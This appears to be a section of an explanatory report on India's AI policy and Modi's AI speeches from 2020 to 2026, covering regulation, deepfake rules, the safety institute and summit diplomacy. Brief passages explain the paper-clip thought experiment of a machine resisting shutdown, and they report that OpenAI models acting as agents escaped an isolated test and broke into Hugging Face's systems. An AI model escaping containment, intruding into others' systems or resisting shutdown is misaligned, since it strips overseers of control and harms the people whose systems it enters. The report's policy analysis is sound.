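These are real products, and India had little comparable when the mission began. They are not especially large compared with the 671-billion-parameter open model that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released in December 2024. The ministry defends them on grounds of independence as much as performance. S. Krishnan, its top civil servant, warned in October that foreign proprietary models could send Indian data abroad and learn from it, webindia123 reported.

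Elsewhere the government has approved far more than it has built. It has approved 543 training labs in vocational colleges and polytechnics, but had set up only 27 by late July, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Work had begun on 22 of the 58 approved AI centres of excellence. Ministries have identified 762 possible uses for AI, and the mission's competitions have put 20 tools into public institutions.

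Modi said in PMINDIA's *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally* that he wants India to be among the top three AI powers "not just in the consumption of AI but in creation". He and his ministers often point out that India already ranks third in Stanford University's index of AI "vibrancy", though it is far behind the United States and China. Factors such as a large pool of programmers also raise a country's score in the index.

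### From an advisory to guidelines

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Modi was a fascist, and the chatbot replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister, accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March the ministry issued an advisory that told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI model. This requirement was the ministry's first attempt to control AI models, and it lasted two weeks.

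Founders and investors protested that needing permission would cripple small companies, and lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to require it. Chandrasekhar said he had meant only large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but still asked companies to warn users that such models might be unreliable.

The ministry then took a much lighter approach. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drew up the *AI Governance Guidelines*, which the ministry published on 5 November 2025. The guidelines, which do not bind companies, set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint". They recommend creating a group of officials to coordinate policy, an expert committee to advise that group and a national database of AI incidents.

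In December 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). It argued that the Information Technology Act, data protection law and industry regulators could address many of the risks. The law against impersonation, for instance, applies whether or not a fraudster uses AI. Ministers also worry that a broad law would become outdated quickly and burden startups. Vaishnaw favours what he calls a "techno-legal" approach, which combines legal duties with technical tools such as deepfake detectors.

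Critics answer that existing laws mostly punish harm after it happens and do not require anyone to test a model first. The laws also offer weak protection when the state itself uses AI, since the government can exempt its own agencies from the data protection law. Modi has said that AI can improve the targeting of welfare and help detect fraud. Telangana, a southern state then run by a regional party, had already tried this with Samagra Vedika, a system that combined government databases to find people who did not qualify for subsidised food. Officials cancelled ration cards based on its results, and later checks found that thousands of the families were eligible. The guidelines would not give such families a new right to an explanation or an appeal.

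Some of the pressure for an AI law came from Modi's own party, the BJP. In December 2025 one of its members of Parliament, Bharti Pardhi, introduced a private member's bill that would create an AI ethics committee and allow fines of up to Rs 5 crore, though such bills almost never pass in India.

### Labels for AI-generated content

On 10 February 2026 the government introduced binding rules for deepfakes by amending its rules for online platforms. The changes took effect ten days later. Services that let people create realistic synthetic images, video or audio must label the results prominently and, where technically feasible, embed data identifying their origin. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated, use technical tools to check the answer, and label the upload if it is. The rules exempt routine editing, such as adjusting the colours in a photograph.

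An earlier draft had required the label to cover at least 10% of an image. The ministry dropped that requirement after companies objected, but it cut the time for removing unlawful content after an official order from 36 hours to three. That deadline applies to all such content, including posts made without AI. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, argued that three hours leaves no time for a person to review an order, so platforms will delete lawful posts to be safe. This is a serious objection, particularly because the government issues many of the orders itself. But a fake video can reach millions of people within the 36 hours previously allowed.

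### A law after all?

Vaishnaw changed position in October 2026. On 8 October he promised a consultation paper within 30 days as the basis for AI regulations. He said that "AI cannot be regulated by just having a law" and that industry would have a large part in carrying out the rules (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warranted a law as well as more regulation. EconoTimes noted that he did not explain what had changed his mind.

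The consultation paper did not appear on time. In early December the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). That may be a fair reason to revise a draft, but AI will probably keep advancing while the ministry prepares the next one.

Work on copyright has also fallen behind schedule. In December 2025 a government committee proposed letting AI companies train on any work they could lawfully access, in return for compulsory royalties. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

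### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Modi and his junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, have described the status of the IndiaAI Safety Institute differently. In an interview around the February 2026 summit, Modi said that its "launch" in January 2025 had given India a dedicated mechanism for safe AI. In July 2026 Prasada told Parliament that the institute "is being established", according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026).

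Prasada's wording is closer to the facts. Vaishnaw announced the institute in January 2025. He planned it as a hub, with universities and other partners doing the research, so it did not open as a laboratory with its own large staff. Its clearest activity is the work the mission funds under Safe and Trusted AI. By late 2025 the mission had selected 13 projects, some before the institute existed. They include tools to detect faked voices and video, methods for making a model forget particular data, and a study of gender bias in farming chatbots. The November 2025 guidelines also gave the institute the job of testing AI systems and advising on their risks.

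Neither Modi nor Prasada named a director, any staff or a completed test of a leading model. The Rs 20 crore for Safe and Trusted AI is also tiny compared with the £100 million Britain put into the taskforce that became its safety institute. By May 2024, the British institute was publishing tests of leading models. The Indian institute looks more like a small research programme than a body that could tell ministers whether a new model is dangerous.

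### One crore trainees

In his Independence Day speech on 15 August 2026, Modi promised to train one crore young people in AI skills within a year. He wanted young Indians to "lead in the AI era", according to The Pioneer's *Modi unveils AI skilling push for one crore youth* (2026).

The promise followed weeks of unrest among the young people it was meant for. In July a movement called the Cockroach Janta Party led protests over leaked exam papers and irregular recruitment, which ended with the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resigning. DW's *Modi promises exam coaching, AI training for youth* (2026) described the unrest as the biggest challenge to Modi's government since 2014 and the training pledge as an attempt to appease young people. In the same speech, Modi offered free online coaching for competitive exams, which answered their complaints more directly. AI training does not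 stop exam papers leaking, though it may help some young people find work.

*PM announces AI skilling of 1 crore youth in one year* (2026), the official summary on narendramodi.in, gives no budget or syllabus and does not define what counts as training. To reach one crore (10 million) people in a year, the government would have to train about 27,000 a day. Even if all 543 planned labs were open, each would need to take more than 18,000 students in the year. Most of the training will therefore have to be short and online. The IndiaAI Mission already had such a course, a free four-and-a-half-hour introduction called YUVA AI for All. The mission launched it in November 2025, also with a target of one crore people.

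There is little sign so far of how the government will reach that number. A week after the speech, the National Skill Development Corporation, a public-private training body, started a cloud and AI programme with Amazon Web Services for 1.5 lakh learners, according to Rediff's *NSDC And AWS Launch Major Cloud And AI Skilling Initiative* (2026). Even if the government counts them all towards Modi's pledge, they would make up only 1.5% of it.

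## Modi on AI at international summits, 2020–2026

In nearly all his speeches on AI to foreign audiences, Modi calls for poorer countries to have access to the technology and for governments to agree on common rules for it. He has said more about what the rules should achieve than about who would enforce them.

### Before Paris

In October 2020 Modi opened RAISE, his government's online conference on "responsible AI for social empowerment". He wanted India to become a global hub for AI. He also said that trust in AI depended on accountability and transparent algorithms, and that the world had to stop non-state groups from turning AI into a weapon.

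Three years later India held the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and the group's leaders agreed in New Delhi on a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI. That December Modi hosted the Global Partnership on AI, whose 29 members were mostly rich democracies, and gave one of his gloomiest speeches on the subject. He said AI could become the century's greatest tool for development but could also help destroy the century. He worried about terrorists getting AI weapons, and suggested an audit that would classify AI tools as red, yellow or green according to their capabilities. He did not repeat that suggestion in his main speeches in Paris or at the 2026 summit.

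### Paris, February 2025

The first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was about the dangers of the most advanced models. By the third, the AI Action Summit in Paris, the agenda had widened to energy, access and the public uses of AI. Modi co-chaired the Paris summit with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who invited him to give the opening address, according to the Embassy of India, Paris (2025).

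Modi began with what he called a simple experiment. According to the text on PMINDIA, he said that an AI app can explain a medical report in plain language, but if asked to draw someone writing with their left hand, it will most likely draw a right-handed writer. Image generators learn from huge collections of pictures in which most people write with their right hand, and this pattern can be strong enough to override a direct request.

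The same fault matters more in a clinic or a welfare office than in a drawing of a hand. In an interview with the news agency ANI a year later, Modi applied the point to India, saying that a system trained mainly on English or on city life may serve villagers and speakers of regional languages badly. As a remedy, he had asked in Paris for data sets "free from biases". Nobody can fully achieve that, but broader data would help with the cases he described.

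Modi also called for shared standards and for open-source systems, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. He wanted models to need less data and power, and pointed out that the human brain can write poetry using less power than most lightbulbs.

Near the end, he responded to people who worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans by saying that nobody but humans "holds the key to our collective future". This is a statement about responsibility and does not address the worry. Those who fear superhuman AI mostly agree that humans are in control today, but they think humans could lose that control or gradually give it away.

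In his closing remarks, Modi offered to host the next summit and asked for the Global Partnership to include more of the Global South, according to narendramodi.in's *PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit* (2025). India, China and France were among the 61 signatories of the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. That July, Modi spoke in Rio de Janeiro at a summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. He asked governments to give equal priority to AI's risks and to innovation, according to The Tribune's *PM Modi calls for working together for responsible AI*.

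### MANAV

Modi presented his own set of principles on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He named it MANAV, the Hindi word for "human", and explained each letter in the speech, which PMINDIA published:

- **M**oral and ethical systems: developers must build AI on ethical guidelines.
- **A**ccountable governance: transparent rules and "robust oversight".
- **N**ational sovereignty: data belongs to those who generate it.
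- **A**ccessible and inclusive: AI must be a "multiplier" and not a monopoly.
- **V**alid and legitimate: AI must be lawful and verifiable.

Most governments could accept all five without changing anything they do. The third, national sovereignty, is the most interesting because Modi soon changed its meaning. *At the AI Impact Summit, India charts a human-centric path* (Modi, 2026), an article published after the summit, explained it as "respect for national rights over data". The speech had seemed to give a farmer some claim over the records of her own fields, but the article gives that claim to the state.

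Modi told the summit that India "sees fortune in AI", while some people see only fear. But he also compared AI to nuclear power, which can destroy as well as build. He wanted to give AI "the open sky" but keep humans in command, just as GPS suggests a route but the driver decides which way to go.

He went further the same day in a session for leaders, where, according to PMINDIA's summary, he cited the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. Someone tells a very capable machine to make as many paper clips as possible. The machine has no malice, but paper clips are its only goal, so it turns every resource it can reach into them and resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because that would mean fewer paper clips. Modi concluded that AI needs clear human values and that humans must always set its direction. Both are difficult in Bostrom's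 example, because nobody knows how to write down human values completely, and a machine that can outwit its owners may not let them correct the mistake. It was also a strange example to choose, because a few hours earlier Modi had said that India does not see fear in AI.

Modi also told the leaders that AI training should respect data sovereignty and draw on a trusted global data framework, because unreliable data leads to unreliable results. He asked for a "glass box" instead of a "black box", by which he meant that companies should make the safety rules they set for their systems visible and verifiable. This is easier to fix than the problem engineers usually mean by "black box", which is that they cannot follow how a model reaches an answer. Publishing the rules would let outsiders compare companies' promises, but somebody would still have to test a model to find out whether it follows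 them.

In the ANI interview, also on PMINDIA, Modi asked for a "global compact on AI" that would include human oversight, transparency, safety by design (building safeguards in from the start), and strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He compared it to the international rules for aviation and shipping. If he meant the comparison literally, it would be by far his most demanding proposal, because a new type of airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified it. In 2024, India tried to make companies get permission before releasing untested models, but dropped the requirement after two weeks.

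### The AI summit declaration

By 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had signed the summit's declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and the total later rose to 91. The signatories included China, Russia, the European Union and both governments that had refused to sign in Paris.

The declaration sets out voluntary principles under seven headings, which the organisers called "chakras", according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). They cover access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, efficiency and resilience, science, economic growth, social empowerment and skills. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) quotes the wording on access, in which governments recognised "the importance of enhancing the affordability" of AI resources but took on no obligation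 to pay for it.

Vaishnaw, the IT minister, called the summit a "grand success" and said it had drawn more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). He also said the world had accepted Modi's human-centric vision. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) was less positive. It reported that many people had hoped the summit, the first of the series in the Global South, would help middle-sized powers keep AI's benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. Some who wanted a real shift in AI governance left with mixed feelings because the week produced a lot of investment but little that was binding.

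Both accounts are fair. India needed diplomatic skill to get the United States, China and Russia to sign the same text in a year when they agreed on little else. But they could sign easily because the text required nothing of them, so their signatures are weak evidence that they have adopted Modi's views.

### From Evian to the BRICS declaration

At the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026, Modi said that the real test of AI was how much it empowers ordinary people, not how powerful machines become. He also stressed child safety, warning that the same AI that can teach children can expose them to misinformation, deepfakes and exploitation. IANS's *PM Modi urges global AI standards, child safety at G7 Summit* (2026) reported that he asked for common standards, testing frameworks and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. He also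 likened MANAV to a recent message from Pope Leo XIV about keeping AI under meaningful human control.

His most pointed request was that all democratic countries should have access to AI models that can protect their essential computer systems from cyberattacks. The United States had just restricted foreigners' use of some of the most advanced models, as Jacob (2026) noted in *Technology can lead to progress only when it is democratized*. That article reports on Modi's speech at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, the day after he made the request. "For India, AI means 'All Inclusive'," he said there. Access for democracies is a narrower aim than the "global common good" he had asked for in February, but it was a sensible one to put to the G7, whose members include the United States.

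In July a junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, gave India's position at a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva. He supported human oversight but said that developing countries first had to close their "glaring capacity gaps", according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

Modi hosted the BRICS leaders in New Delhi in September. In their declaration of 12 September, the leaders recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and development (Zhang, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 2026). Modi wanted the Global South to move from "rule taker" to "rule-shaper", and said in his closing remarks that it must have an equal part in making future technologies and the rules for them (Prokerala, *New Delhi Declaration gives clear direction to shared resolve*, 2026).

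By then Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, had called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed him. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, complained that the BRICS leaders had acknowledged AI's risks but proposed no restraints on the most advanced development. MK wanted India to argue for a temporary pause that outsiders could verify, with independent evaluators inside the companies and agreed levels of capability that would trigger more testing or a halt. Business Standard's October column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), named for the principle of non-violence, likewise argued that India could not be a bystander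 to superintelligence.

There is a reasonable case for Modi's different priorities. India does not build the most advanced models, so the spread of AI and its consequences are more immediate concerns there, according to analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026). A pause could also preserve the lead of American and Chinese companies, as MK acknowledged. But these models can still harm a country that does not build them, which is a good reason for it to want a say in how fast others develop them. Modi's demand for a part in making the rules would fit that argument well.

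He does not appear to have used it. By early December he had made no prominent public response to the proposals for international limits. On 27 October he told a science conference that India should create new technology and shape its direction, according to The New Indian Express's *India must embrace future technologies, lead world in creating them* (2026). When he spoke about AI again on 21 November, to vocational trainees in Lucknow, he spoke about jobs.

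### Which risks worry him most

The table lists the risks roughly by how much attention Modi gives them in these speeches, his article and the interview.

| Risk | How much he says | Remedy he offers |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | A regular theme, nearly always optimistic | Training, retraining and lifelong learning |
| Deepfakes | A regular theme since 2023 | Labels, watermarks and shared standards for tracing a file's source |
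| Harm to children | Brief in New Delhi, prominent at Evian | Child-safe design, family guidance, common standards |
| Bias | The opening of the Paris speech and one interview answer | Broader data, especially in Indian languages |
| Crime, terrorism and cyberattacks | Frequent but short | Bans, cooperation, and access to advanced models for defence |
| Loss of human control | A few sentences at a time | Human oversight and human values |

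Modi is most specific about deepfakes. He compares labels on digital content, which India has made compulsory, to nutrition labels on food. He offers a principle on loss of control of AI, but has not said who would oversee a powerful model, what they would look for, or whether they could stop a company from releasing it.

His comparison with GPS helps to explain why. A driver can ignore a navigation app because the app cannot turn the wheel. But many AI systems now act as agents, which run programs and use other people's computers without waiting for approval at each step. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were acting as agents.

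### Jobs and the speed of change

In Paris, and again in the interview, Modi argued that history shows technology does not eliminate work but changes its nature, and that new kinds of jobs appear. In New Delhi, he gave the example of the internet, which he said had created jobs nobody had imagined.

But he also says that AI is unlike earlier technologies. In his article he wrote that changes which once took decades "can unfold within weeks". This weakens his earlier claim, though they could both be true. When machines replaced farm workers, many older workers stayed until they retired, and their children learned other trades. Someone whose job changes within weeks doesn't have that much time to adjust, and retraining often takes months or years.

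Even slow changes hurt many people, and the new jobs did not always appear where the old ones were lost. In the nineteenth century, cheap machine-made cloth from Britain ruined many Indian spinners and weavers, while the mill jobs were in Lancashire. Historians disagree about the scale of the loss, but the example is uncomfortable for a country that sells software and office work to foreign clients. Unlike a loom, AI can also learn many kinds of work, so it may take some of the new jobs too.

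Modi's best reply is that AI multiplies what people can do. He expects it to help doctors, teachers and lawyers reach more people, which is plausible in a country with too few doctors. The argument is less convincing for outsourcing, where a client that needs fewer hours of work will buy fewer. Modi conceded in the interview that AI was a challenge for India's IT industry, then cited projections that the industry's revenue could reach $400 billion by 2030, though revenue can grow that much without employment growing.

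In Lucknow he went further, saying, "No one can take away the livelihood of a skilled person," according to Prokerala's *'Skills, not AI, will secure livelihoods'* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *PM Modi Says AI Cannot Replace Skilled Workers* (2026) reports that he praised the city's chikankari, a traditional embroidery, as an example of the skills that once made India known abroad. His claim is wrong as a general rule, because programmers and translators are also skilled, and AI already does a good deal of what clients used to pay them for. It may hold for some time for embroidery and much other manual work.

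### Open code and national sovereignty

In New Delhi, Modi criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a "strategic asset" and develop it in secret. He argued that "millions of young minds" can make AI safer if developers share their code.

This works fairly well for ordinary software, where a volunteer can read the code, spot a flaw and publish a fix. But an AI model's behaviour depends mostly on its billions of parameters, or weights, and nobody can find a dangerous tendency by reading them. Releasing the weights still helps, because independent researchers can run tests that a company might not allow, and a small Indian firm can adapt the model to a local language.

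However, anyone who has the weights can also train away the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. That makes several of Modi's other aims harder. Someone making deepfakes can choose an open model and remove the watermark, and a ban on terrorist use is difficult to enforce when the model runs on the terrorist's own computer. Modi has not said whether any model would be too dangerous to release.

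His stress on sovereignty fits with openness better than it first seems, because a country that has downloaded a model can run it on its own machines, and no foreign government can switch it off. The American restrictions in June strengthened that argument.

Outsiders can check a model for bias much more easily if they can see its training data, but a government that claims "national rights over data" may refuse to show it to them. The global compact would face the same conflict, because inspectors could enforce its rules only if governments let them examine systems that many of those governments, including India's, want to keep under national control.
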